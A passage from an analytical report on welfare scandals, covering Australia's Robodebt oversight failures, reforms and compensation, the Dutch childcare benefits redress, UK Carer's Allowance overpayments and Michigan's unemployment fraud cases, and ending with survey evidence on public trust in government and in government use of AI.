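### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

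The Ombudsman could investigate without waiting for an appeal. In January 2017, after many complaints, the office opened an "own-motion" investigation, one begun on its own initiative. In February it asked DSS for any legal advice on averaging.

DSS sent the unfavourable 2014 advice and the favourable 2017 advice in one document, with an explanation of why they differed. The royal commission found, in findings reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, that the explanation contained three false claims: that Human Services had changed how it would use averaging after DSS raised concerns in 2015, that DSS had therefore dropped its view that the law had to change, and that the 2014 lawyers had considered a different proposal. DSS held back its instructions to those lawyers, which described essentially the scheme that the government later introduced and would have shown that the third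 claim was false.

The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with legal and policy requirements. Human Services had paused it in January to make changes, and then resumed it.

The Ombudsman's office had stronger powers than it used. It could issue a formal notice requiring a person to produce documents or answer questions, and ignoring one without a reasonable excuse was an offence. It relied on requests, which carried no penalty if ignored, because it assumed public servants would act in good faith. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* summarises these findings, including the royal commission's view that weaknesses in the Ombudsman's processes contributed. The office could also have referred the legal question to the tribunal for an opinion, but did not.

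A formal notice might not have been enough, because officials who were willing to mislead the Ombudsman in a letter might also have answered a notice incompletely, though at greater personal risk. A referral to the tribunal would have been harder to evade, because tribunal members could read the legislation for themselves and many had already concluded that averaging did not prove a debt.

The Ombudsman's finding was weak evidence by the test described earlier, because an agency running an unlawful scheme could get the same result by choosing which documents to send. The public should have been able to treat the finding as strong evidence, and a citizen in 2017 had no way of knowing that it was weak.

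### What the anti-corruption commission found

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two of the six people whom the royal commission referred had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct: Catherine Halbert of DSS, Annette Musolino and Kathryn Campbell of Human Services, and the former minister, Scott Morrison. It accepted that Morrison had relied on his department's advice and had not realised that the cabinet submission was misleading.

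These findings are narrower than those of the royal commission, which had found that Halbert, too, knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. The anti-corruption commission agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of how officials ran the scheme, but stressed that serious maladministration often does not meet the legal definition of corruption.

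It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because the evidence that a criminal court could hear was too weak. Its own findings needed proof only on the balance of probabilities. This gap arises partly from its power to compel people to answer questions. That power helps it find out what happened, but a prosecutor may then be unable to use the answers.

In April 2024 the commission decided to take no action on any of the six referrals. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge then reconsidered the decision, and the commission investigated. The inspector's oversight worked in this case, but too late to help anyone with a debt. The result came nine years after Wilson misled the Ombudsman, and by then both she and Withnell had retired.

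### Why Dutch judges upheld the repayments

In Australia, the department kept the legal question away from the courts. Dutch parents did get to court, but for years the judges mostly sided with the tax authority. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry found that the administrative courts had helped keep the harsh system in place and neglected their duty to protect individuals.

The highest court for these cases is a division of the Council of State, which had recommended a hardship clause before the childcare system began. Its judges read the law as requiring the tax authority to apply its all-or-nothing rule and then reclaim the full amount, however severe the consequences for the family.

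The judges had respectable reasons for this reading. Under the statute, a person owed the whole amount to be recovered, and the cabinet had turned down the hardship clause, which suggested that lawmakers wanted strict rules. Judges are rightly wary of rewriting a law just because they dislike its results. Once the highest court had settled on an interpretation, district judges had good reason to follow it, since a milder ruling would probably be overturned on appeal. Each judge also saw one family's file at a time, which made it hard to tell that officials were treating whole groups as suspects.

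But in October 2019 the court abandoned both parts of its interpretation. It now held that parents could keep an allowance in proportion to the costs they had paid, and that the authority could reduce a repayment after weighing the consequences. The legislation had not changed, so the milder reading must have been available earlier. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the court conceded that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

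Parliament shared the blame for the harsh law, as its second inquiry accepted, and the executive ignored an internal warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the benefits department, wrote in a memo that the department had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In Australia, too, an internal lawyer had identified the problem years before the government admitted it.

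The lessons of Australia's reforms apply only partly to the Dutch case. Publishing tribunal rulings helps claimants when the rulings favour them, but Dutch officials could cite published judgments in support of what they were doing. Parents therefore needed judges to reconsider their own case law or parliament to change the statute.

### Carer's Allowance in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Carer's Allowance to people who care for someone for at least 35 hours a week. A carer who earns even slightly more than a weekly limit loses the whole payment for that week. In 2024–25 the limit was £151 and the allowance £81.90. Someone who earned £1 too much every week for a year therefore owed £4,258.80 for £52 of excess earnings.

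Here the DWP received useful automatic alerts from tax data when a carer's earnings seemed too high, but staff checked only about half of them. If an official had phoned that carer after four weeks, she would have owed £327.60. Instead, many carers heard nothing for months or years and then received a demand for thousands of pounds.

The National Audit Office and a parliamentary committee both reported on the problem in 2019. The debts kept growing, and in 2024 more than 130,000 carers still owed money. Liz Sayce, a disability rights expert, then led an independent review for the government, which reported in November 2025. She put most of the blame on the system rather than on carers. She also criticised the department's guidance on averaging earnings that vary from week to week.

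The DWP and parliament both knew about the unread alerts, but neither the auditors nor the committee could order the department to hire enough staff to read them. The department could easily answer its critics by pointing to carers' duty to report changes in their earnings, but this was a poor answer where the department already had the information.

### Six ways to resist a challenge

These responses fit a wider pattern. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable organisation that built, used or governed an AI system. The team selected them from 87 candidates found through an incident database, earlier research and news reports. Three researchers coded the cases and sorted the institutions' reactions into six types. The table matches each type with an act in the welfare cases,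 though the matching is a matter of judgement.

| Response | Example from the welfare cases |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Human Services assumed that an overpayment was the claimant's fault and added a 10% fee |
| Deny or downplay harm | A Dutch minister at first treated the 232 families in the Ombudsman's report as an isolated case |
| Restrict contestation | Some Australians reported that officials refused them a formal internal review or steered them to an informal reassessment |
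| Justify the algorithm | Australian officials insisted in 2017 that the way they calculated debts had not changed |
| Avoid scrutiny | DSS withheld the 2014 instructions to its lawyers from the Ombudsman |
| Concede strategically or delay | Human Services gave up individual debts after tribunal losses and kept averaging everyone else's income |

The list helps people plan a challenge, because each response calls for a different reply. If the agency cancels a claimant's debt just before a hearing, a second claimant needs to be ready to continue the challenge. If the agency says the harm is isolated, challengers need a count of similar cases.

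It is much less useful as a test of bad faith. Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented, high-impact disputes, so their sample can't show how often institutions behave this way. An honest agency also defends a system that works, and the Dutch minister may have sincerely believed that the 232 families were an exception. The worst acts in the table differ from ordinary defensiveness because officials said something false or hid a document that would have shown it to be false.

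### Which repairs are now law?

The Robodebt Royal Commission made five recommendations about the tribunal and five about the Ombudsman. The government accepted nine outright and one in principle. The recommendations vary a good deal in legal force.

| Recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 20.1 and 20.3: bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials and the DSS secretary | Accepted, through internal procedures |
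| 20.2: train the department's lawyers to handle tribunal rulings properly | Accepted, through training |
| 20.4: publish significant first-tier rulings | Enacted in 2024 |
| 20.5: revive the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the review system | Enacted in 2024 |
| 21.1: impose a duty to assist the Ombudsman | Enacted in February 2025 |
| 21.2: strengthen the Ombudsman's access to records | Enacted in February 2025 |
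| 21.3: have an agency's lawyers oversee its replies to own-motion investigations | Accepted in principle, with a different rule |
| 21.4: keep a log of communications with the agency | Adopted as the Ombudsman's practice |
| 21.5: let the Ombudsman refer legal questions to the new tribunal | Accepted, by amending the law |

The government's objection to recommendation 21.3 was sensible. Some agencies have no legal division, and in others the lawyers may have been involved in the events under investigation, as they were in Robodebt. The government promised instead that nobody directly involved would lead or oversee an agency's reply. In February 2026 it told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that it had implemented all five Ombudsman recommendations.

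### Would they bind a department determined to mislead?

The Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) requires agency heads and their staff to use their "best endeavours" to help the Ombudsman. The Act sets no penalty for breaking this duty, though a breach may lead to disciplinary action under the public service's code of conduct. Officials who lied to the Ombudsman in 2017 already risked prison under the general criminal law, so a duty without a penalty would probably not have changed their minds.

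The duty may have more effect on officials who are merely defensive. The law professor Matthew Groves told the Senate committee that it could encourage agencies to look beyond the literal wording of a request and ask whether the Ombudsman ought to know anything else. Officials who would never lie might still answer only what they were asked, but they can no longer do so with a clear conscience.

The new access powers matter more because they depend less on the agency's honesty. The Ombudsman can now search an agency's electronic records remotely during an investigation. In 2017 such a search could have found the instructions to the lawyers and the early briefings about changing the law, and either would have undermined DSS's explanation.

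An obstructive agency would still have some ways to resist. The Ombudsman must give written notice before a remote search, and the agency can refuse to help if access would pose an unacceptable security risk, although investigators could then visit in person. The Attorney-General can also block access to particular documents by certificate. Failing to provide reasonable help is an offence, but the maximum fine is 10 penalty units, or about A$3,300 when the Act began. The government expected agencies to restrict access to irrelevant databases. The Ombudsman objected that his office, not the agency under investigation, must decide what is relevant. The Senate committee asked the government to make the purpose of the power clearer.

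The Ombudsman also has to use its powers. Fellows (2024), in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*, expects the new powers to make no difference to most investigations but to give the office an option when an agency acts in bad faith. But in 2017 the Ombudsman did not recognise bad faith in time to use the powers it already had. It would be safer to search the records routinely in any investigation that depends on legal advice, since investigators can't tell in advance which agencies are lying.

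Investigators cannot find a document that officials avoided creating. In 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's problems, and the contract included a final report. The royal commission found that the department paid the balance of the contract without receiving the report. When the anti-corruption commission asked PwC for any record of an instruction not to finish the report, PwC had none.

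The tribunal reforms are stronger on paper. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. It must publish any ruling that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy, so a department gains much less by quietly accepting a loss. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend a first-tier hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decision other members must usually consider.

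Kyrou is confident that these changes together would stop another Robodebt, and thinks the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. He concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by the panel. It could, for example, cancel the claimant's debt before the hearing, as happened to Masterton. The Ombudsman's power to refer a legal question could help, because the tribunal could still answer the question after the department cancelled one person's debt. The tribunal would give only an opinion, but a department that ignored it would find it much harder to claim that the law was unclear.

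An early test of the new system, over a method of dividing a person's pay between benefit fortnights called income apportionment, had mixed results. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026), an agency appealed against a tribunal ruling on the method and paused the affected cases, which was proper. But if a person asked for a decision anyway, the agency applied the interpretation the tribunal had rejected. In a separate matter, an agency said publicly it would not follow a court's interpretation until it had won its appeal.

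The Administrative Review Council's *ARC Statement of Position* records that the tribunal's president reported the problem in December 2024, two months after the tribunal opened. That was far quicker than anything that happened under Robodebt, but the council did not publish its answer until June 2026. It said that an agency may appeal, ask for a ruling to be suspended, or pause similar cases, but must otherwise apply the law as the court or tribunal has stated it. The statement is guidance, and a claimant whose agency ignored it would probably have to go back to the tribunal.

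The public also still can't see what happens at internal review, the earliest stage of the process. Services Australia publishes no figures on how many people ask for a review, how many succeed or how long they wait, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper*. The old tribunal changed 49% of the social security payment decisions it received at the first tier in 2023–24, up from 26% the year before. Some of that rise may reflect rulings on income apportionment. If the agency published its internal review figures, which it should already have, a similar jump in successful reviews could reveal a faulty rule months before the first case reached the tribunal.

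## Have the people who were harmed been compensated?

Deanna Amato got her money back within months of suing, but some of the people whom Robodebt harmed most will not receive compensation until 2028 at the earliest. To provide redress, an agency has to cancel the wrong decision and return any money it took. It should also pay for further harm, such as an illness or a lost home, and acknowledge that it was wrong. These steps can happen years apart, and a government can do some of them well and others badly. If a person lost her flat over a false debt of A$3,000, a refund returns the A$3,000 but does not compensate her for losing the flat.

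### Australia's refunds and first settlement

The Australian government was quickest at cancelling debts and returning money. After conceding Amato's case, it began in 2020 to refund debts based on averaged income. Its records showed who had paid and how much, so people did not have to prove anything.

Katherine Prygodicz and other welfare recipients started a class action in 2019, and the government settled it the following year. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the terms the court approved in June 2021 required the government to pay A$112 million in interest and legal costs. It also had to stop pursuing invalid debts and accept court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. The interest compensated people for the time they went without their money, but the settlement paid nothing for eviction, illness or months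 of calls from debt collectors.

### The evidence that reopened the case

In 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for extra time to appeal against that settlement. They argued that it was too low given the evidence later presented to the royal commission. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), group members and their lawyers had not seen this evidence when they settled, because it was not relevant to the claim as they had framed it.

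Much of the new evidence concerned what officials had known. When Murphy approved the first settlement, he thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then uncovered the 2014 legal advice, the misleading cabinet submission and the false account given to the Ombudsman. An official who harms someone by knowingly exceeding their powers may commit misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong for which a court can award much more than interest. If Knox and Mandell had succeeded in setting the settlement aside, group members could have brought new claims.

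Information Age reported that the government decided not to defend the appeal. It settled in September 2025, agreeing to pay A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. By then, about 125,000 people had registered and Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Most of that total appears to be debts that the government refunded or cancelled, which it had no right to collect.

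The official acknowledgement is a little contradictory. Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* and blamed the previous government, yet the settlement contains no admission of liability. Settlements commonly omit one, and the omission probably does claimants little harm, because a court had already declared debts invalid and a royal commission had publicly explained what went wrong.

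### Who gets what, and when

Claimants can ask for a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The settlement notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for people if the government had collected more from them than they owed. Others who had received an averaged debt would get A$350 to A$1,000, but only if they had evidence that the debt had caused them a financial loss or an injury.

Through an individual assessment, claimants can receive up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience resulting from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a physical or psychiatric injury. To claim for an injury, they need evidence from a medical practitioner and must show that the debt materially contributed to the injury. If a debt contributed to someone's death, a person close to them can claim for a resulting psychiatric illness. These payments come out of one fixed sum, so claimants may get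 less than they lost if the total claimed is too high.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page updated on 21 October 2026, Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. Someone who fell ill over a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years for compensation.

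The government proposed exempting compensation payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the bill within eight days of its introduction in September 2026 (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). Recipients still have to tell Services Australia if their bank balance or assets change, which could affect their benefits.

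The settlement's litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, sought A$71.25 million, or 15% of the compensation. The court halved that, and the funder is appealing (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Even if the lower figure stands, funding, legal and administrative costs could take about a fifth of the whole A$548.5 million settlement. Administration alone could cost A$480 per registered claimant, more than the lowest fixed payment proposed.

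### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government promised much more money per person and has struggled to deliver all of it. In 2020 the cabinet expected to compensate several thousand parents. By June 2026 it had paid 44,000 (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Each recognised victim is entitled to €30,000, or more if their losses were higher (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken*, 2026). The flat payments therefore come to at least €1.3 billion, excluding extra compensation and the cost of the staff who assess it.

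The government had finished nearly all its full assessments of individual files by early 2026, as its progress report for January to June records (1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026)). The long queue now is for the extra compensation, which parents can seek by several routes:

- At SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, parents tell their story and the foundation then works out the damage. This takes about three months, and some regions have a waiting list.
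- On MijnHerstel, an online portal, parents list the losses for which they want compensation. An offer can follow within a month.
- A committee on actual damage, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade, also handles claims.
- Since late September 2026, parents have been able to ask for an individual calculation of their losses instead of standard amounts for each kind of damage.

In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month. It needed to complete at least 675 a month for everyone entitled to extra compensation to have a proposal by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At that rate SGH would finish about 10,000 claims by the deadline, which would take until roughly the middle of 2029 at 300 a month. Around 1,000 people had signed up with SGH but seen no further step.

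The minister in charge is Sandra Palmen, the former legal adviser whose 2017 memo urged the benefits department to compensate parents. She has set up a taskforce to add capacity at SGH. She could also steer parents to the faster portal, but four in five choose SGH. They may expect more money there, or have a lawyer who prefers it. It also seems likely that many want somebody to listen after years in which officials did not, and that they see the slow conversation as part of the acknowledgement.

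Parents cannot do much to hurry the agency. Dutch courts can order a public body to pay a penalty for each day that a decision is late. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State (Raad van State), stopped imposing these penalties for late decisions on actual damage because the agency was gridlocked. Two lower courts kept imposing them, reasoning that parents would otherwise have no way to get a decision. On 2 December the higher court confirmed that the penalty will stay at zero until at least 3 June 2027. It gives the agency the legal default of two weeks to decide but admits that this is unrealistic. According to the court's own summary, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026), about 16,000 parents were waiting, and by mid-August the agency had started work on only 2,770 of their claims.

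Besides money, families receive wider support from municipalities, and a bill sent to parliament in October 2026 would keep this support available until at least 2030, according to Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

### Did half the money go to the wrong people?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved in the operation and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, payments to those 20,000 parents would total at least €600 million.

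The dispute is about whether parents were sent a "stop letter". The government had decided to count a parent as a victim if the tax authority stopped her allowance without sending one, on the grounds that she had been given no chance to show that she was not committing fraud. NRC's sources said that many of these parents did get a letter, and that the authority had a record of it. Officials warned about this from the start, but the responsible ministers kept staff from using the records. According to the sources, the ministers feared that people would accuse the government of treating citizens unfairly again. The government's audit service confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy.

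The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not determine how many parents it had wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. It added that when the operation began, people widely assumed the letter records were incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had received nothing. Hart van Nederland has reported that parents compensated by mistake will not have to pay anything back.

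NRC's figure is an estimate from insiders, and some of the 20,000 may have had a good claim on other grounds, since a parent who got a letter could still have lost a year's allowance over a trivial error. But the ministry could have tested its assumption that its records were reliable with little effort, and without doubting any individual parent, by checking a few hundred files for the recorded letters.

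### The rulings of 25 November 2026

Some people with strong claims were getting too little. On 25 November the district court in The Hague ruled in the case of a family from whom the state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight years. The mother lost her home twice. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* that she later got back almost €200,000, all of which went on her debts. Her three children had each received between €6,000 and €8,000 from a separate scheme for children and sued for the rest of their losses.

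The state argued that it was liable only to the mother. The court agreed that the rules the state had broken in her case protect the parent who applies for the allowance and don't cover the children's losses. But it held the state liable to the children on a different ground, described in Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges the state to weigh the interests of any child its decisions affect. These children depended on the family's income, and the state could have foreseen that years of mounting repayments would ruin the family, so the court found that the state had breached a duty of care towards them.

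The court called the case exceptional and stressed that other children cannot simply rely on the ruling. It has not yet set an amount of compensation, partly because the family had other problems that may also have harmed the children. It strongly advised both sides to try to settle.

On the same day, the Council of State's judges ruled on the label of "intent or gross negligence", which could prevent a parent from getting a personal repayment plan. Parents who wrongly received this label can claim a separate payment. The agency refused one woman's claim because it found no trace of the label in its systems. She objected that she could not check this, and the judges had agency staff demonstrate at the hearing how they searched.

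The Raad van State decided that the agency does not have to hand over its whole debt-collection file, but that answering "no label found" is not enough. If the agency refused a parent a personal plan for another reason, it has to provide the documents about that refusal. If it finds nothing relevant, it has to explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to what the parent has said. In this woman's case, it has ten weeks to investigate and decide again (Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026)). This division of work is sensible because only the agency can search its own computers.

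The government's response has been brief so far. Palmen's spokesperson said Palmen was studying the children's ruling. On 3 December, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put written questions to her about both rulings (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

### Michigan and the right to damages

In Michigan, people first had to establish that they could claim damages from the state. Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits in 2013 and 2014. The state unemployment agency accused him of fraud, demanded almost US$20,000 and took his tax refunds, then withdrew the accusation and returned his money. He and others sued because the state had violated their right to due process, which includes notice and a fair chance to respond before the state takes someone's property.

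*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. The state argued that the claimants had missed a six-month deadline, counting from the agency's fraud findings. In 2019 the court counted instead from the date the agency took a person's money, which meant Bauserman's claim was on time. This matters because some people, like Amato, don't learn of a debt until their money is gone.

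In July 2022, the court held by four votes to three that people can seek money from the state for violations of their rights under the Michigan constitution, even if no statute provides for it. Exceptions include cases where the legislature has already created an adequate remedy. This route to compensation matters because a federal appeals court later gave the officials who ran the system personal immunity.

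Michigan settled for US$20 million that October, so no court decided how much such a violation is worth. This was in addition to about US$20.8 million in refunds that the agency had announced in 2017 after reviewing its fraud findings. The agency also partly acknowledged the wrong by publishing how many accusations it had withdrawn in that review.

### How much proof to ask for

Robodebt made people produce old payslips. People who claim individually under its settlement are now asked for evidence of an illness or a loss that may be ten years old. A scheme like this can put the burden of proof on the same people again. People who could not afford a doctor at the time will have the fewest medical records, and those who are still unwell will find the forms hardest to complete.

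Accepting every claim also harms people, because each claim from a wrongly recognised parent takes up an assessor's time while families that lost their homes wait. If NRC is right, and wrongly recognised parents are as common among the 16,000 still waiting as among all those compensated, they make up about 7,300 of the 16,000. The real number is probably lower, since people with small losses have less reason to ask for more compensation.

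The three main methods compare as follows.

| Method | What people have to show | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic correction of all similar cases | Usually nothing | Cancels decisions and returns money in bulk | Harm that is not in the agency's records |
| Flat payment | That they belong to the affected group | Pays for ordinary distress without an inquiry into each life | The difference between a bad month and a lost home |
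| Individual assessment | Each loss and its cause | Can match serious harm | People who lack documents or give up |

The evidence supports correcting cases automatically first whenever one faulty rule caused the errors. Australia used its own records to refund people years before it paid anyone for further harm. Michigan's agency reopened unappealed fraud penalties without waiting for claimants to ask. The Dutch wrongs are harder to correct this way because they came from several rules and from officials' judgements about particular groups.

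A government could automatically send a modest flat payment to everyone from whom its agency wrongly took money. The Australian settlement requires people to register, although the government had already refunded many of them and knew who they were. The 125,000 who registered are about a quarter of the 526,000 people in Carney's count. Some of the others were not eligible, but many probably missed the notice or did not want to hear from the agency again. Registration helps because a fixed fund is easier to divide once the number of claimants is known. A government that set the amount per person, instead of the total, would not need to know that number first.

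Agencies still need to assess serious harm individually, and the order in which they take claims greatly affects how long people with severe losses wait. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1,000 of them have suffered severe losses, and assessors finish 300 claims a month. If the assessors take claims in random order, people with severe losses wait almost 17 months on average. Taking the severe cases first would let them finish all 1,000 in under four months, and everyone else's average wait would grow by less than two months. To find the severe cases, an agency could start with facts that it already holds and that claimants can't exaggerate, such as the size of the debt and whether the agency seized wages.

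This combination is a judgement based on three very different scandals. Nobody has run two redress schemes side by side and checked which left people better off. SGH's popularity is also a reason not to design only for speed.

### Redress as evidence about an agency

How an agency treats people it has wronged is good evidence of whether it can be trusted, because putting things right costs money and is therefore hard to fake. An agency that cares mainly about its budget or reputation is much less likely to search its own files for errors and pay people who have not complained.

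The total paid is a poor guide to whether an agency deserves trust. Australia's A$475 million came after a court case, a royal commission and a second class action, so it is better evidence about the people who forced the government to pay than about the department that ran Robodebt. Britain's tax authority restored child benefit payments without a court order, which counts in its favour even though the authority caused the problem. Generous payments are also ambiguous evidence of trustworthiness. The Dutch ministry paid freely, but if NRC's sources are right, it also avoided looking at inconvenient records, a habit that had harmed parents in the first place.

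Liability can also make an agency behave better. A department that only has to refund what it took risks little by demanding money it may not be owed. If it must also pay for the harm, and the money comes out of its own budget, it has a financial reason to check first.

An agency could make this record usable by publishing three dates for every faulty rule: when someone inside first raised the problem, when the agency stopped applying the rule, and when the last person affected received what they were owed. For Robodebt, those dates would be 2014, 2019 and some time after mid-2028.

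## Does public trust follow how well systems deserve it?

Governments rarely publish how long they took to fix a faulty rule, but many measure how much the public trusts them. The Australian government announced in 2026 that 51% of Australians had reported high or moderately high trust in 2025, up from 38% in 2021. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* (2026) presents this as confidence in a public service that embraces new technology and keeps people at the centre. That interpretation assumes that trust rises when institutions become more deserving of it. Surveys and experiments suggest that trust responds to things people can see, such as a short wait or a helpful explanation. There is much less evidence that it responds to whether the decision was right.

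### What people expect of AI in government

The Australian figures come from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its 2025 round covered 38 countries, and the New Zealand part had 2,004 respondents between September and November, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026). The 2025 round also included a new question about how government agencies use AI. Respondents thought about how agencies might use AI in the future and rated their confidence in six outcomes from 0 to 10. A score of 6 or more counted as confident. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives these averages across its member countries:

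| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where and how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

More people expect AI to make government cheaper and more convenient than expect it to be fair. About 35% were not confident of any of the six outcomes, and the OECD calls this group "very skeptical". That label is too strong for some of them, because the group would include anyone who chose the neutral score or "don't know" all six times, and those answers made up as much as a quarter of responses.

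In a separate 2024 survey reported by the OECD, about 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. Fewer than half (44%) were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit applications only when this was safe and trustworthy.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the Alan Turing Institute ran a British survey of 3,513 people in October and November 2024, drawn from a panel recruited at random. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 47% saw AI for assessing eligibility for benefits as beneficial and 59% were concerned about it, up from 44% two years earlier. The most common worries were that officials would rely too heavily on the technology and that it would not account for individual differences.

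Yet only 18% had heard of this use of AI before the survey. Even if everyone who had heard of it was concerned, at least two-thirds of the concerned people were learning of it for the first time. Their concern may well be justified, but it can't be a judgement of how well Britain's benefit systems work. The rise in concern since the earlier survey isn't evidence of such a judgement either. Awareness had barely changed, and concern had grown about all six uses of AI in both rounds, so people had probably become warier of AI in general. The two rounds also questioned different people, and only the second covered Northern Ireland.

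Neither survey reports separate AI figures for people who live on benefits. In the British survey, 68% of people on low incomes were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the public. The OECD found slightly more scepticism among people who felt financially insecure, and still more among people who feared discrimination. These groups overlap with benefit claimants, but many people on low incomes work and claim no benefits.

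Among the opinions the OECD examined, confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately had the strongest link with optimism about government AI. The OECD sees the potential for a "virtuous cycle" in which good governance leads to trustworthy AI and then to more trust. But both measures are opinions, and a generally hopeful person would rate regulation and AI highly even if her government did both badly.

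### What moves trust in public services

The best evidence that trust follows quality comes from a survey about services people have used. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the federal civil service, surveys more than 1,000 people a month. Its report *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) covers over 15,000 responses from July 2024 to June 2025. In it, 62% of respondents said they trusted public services, up four percentage points in a year. People whose trust had risen mostly mentioned shorter waits, better digital services, clearer communication and more helpful staff.

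These are real improvements, and it is reasonable to trust an agency more because of them. But customers can see these improvements, whereas they usually can't see whether a decision is lawful. Someone who paid a Robodebt online without questioning it might have remembered a fairly efficient process. The survey's respondents were also among the least satisfied with how clearly services explain how they make decisions.

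Results for particular services are hard to interpret too. Only 58% of people who applied for a payment from Centrelink, which pays Australia's benefits, were satisfied with applying, compared with 83% of people who applied for a passport. Centrelink may well be worse at handling applications, but the gap could also arise because almost everyone who applies for a passport gets one, while people who are refused a benefit have a reason to be unhappy even if the refusal was correct.

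Trust also varies with things that have little to do with any agency. Among Australians, 75% of those satisfied with their lives trusted public services, compared with 40% of those who were dissatisfied. The gap was slightly wider between those who trusted other people (80%) and those who distrusted them (42%). A cruel benefits decision can make someone's life worse, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 35-point gap between satisfied and dissatisfied people.

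Public mood can also change quickly. The Australian Public Service Commission (2026) reports that in June 2026 trust fell for every institution in another of its surveys, from political parties to ambulance services. Satisfaction with democracy fell from 62.7% to 55.1% in three months. The institutions probably did not all get worse that quickly.

### What did the scandals do to trust?

The Dutch parliamentary inquiry of 2024 warned that "a government that does not see people loses trust" (quoted in DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*). This is plausible, but the committee argued it without measuring the loss of trust.

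By contrast, trust in Australia's federal government rose from 38% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, although the 2023 figure only appears to use the same OECD measure as the other two. The royal commission held its hearings and published its report during this rise, when Australians were hearing the most damaging evidence about Robodebt. They may have given the state credit for investigating itself, or preferred the government they elected in 2022. The end of the pandemic could also have affected the figures. National averages can't separate these explanations.

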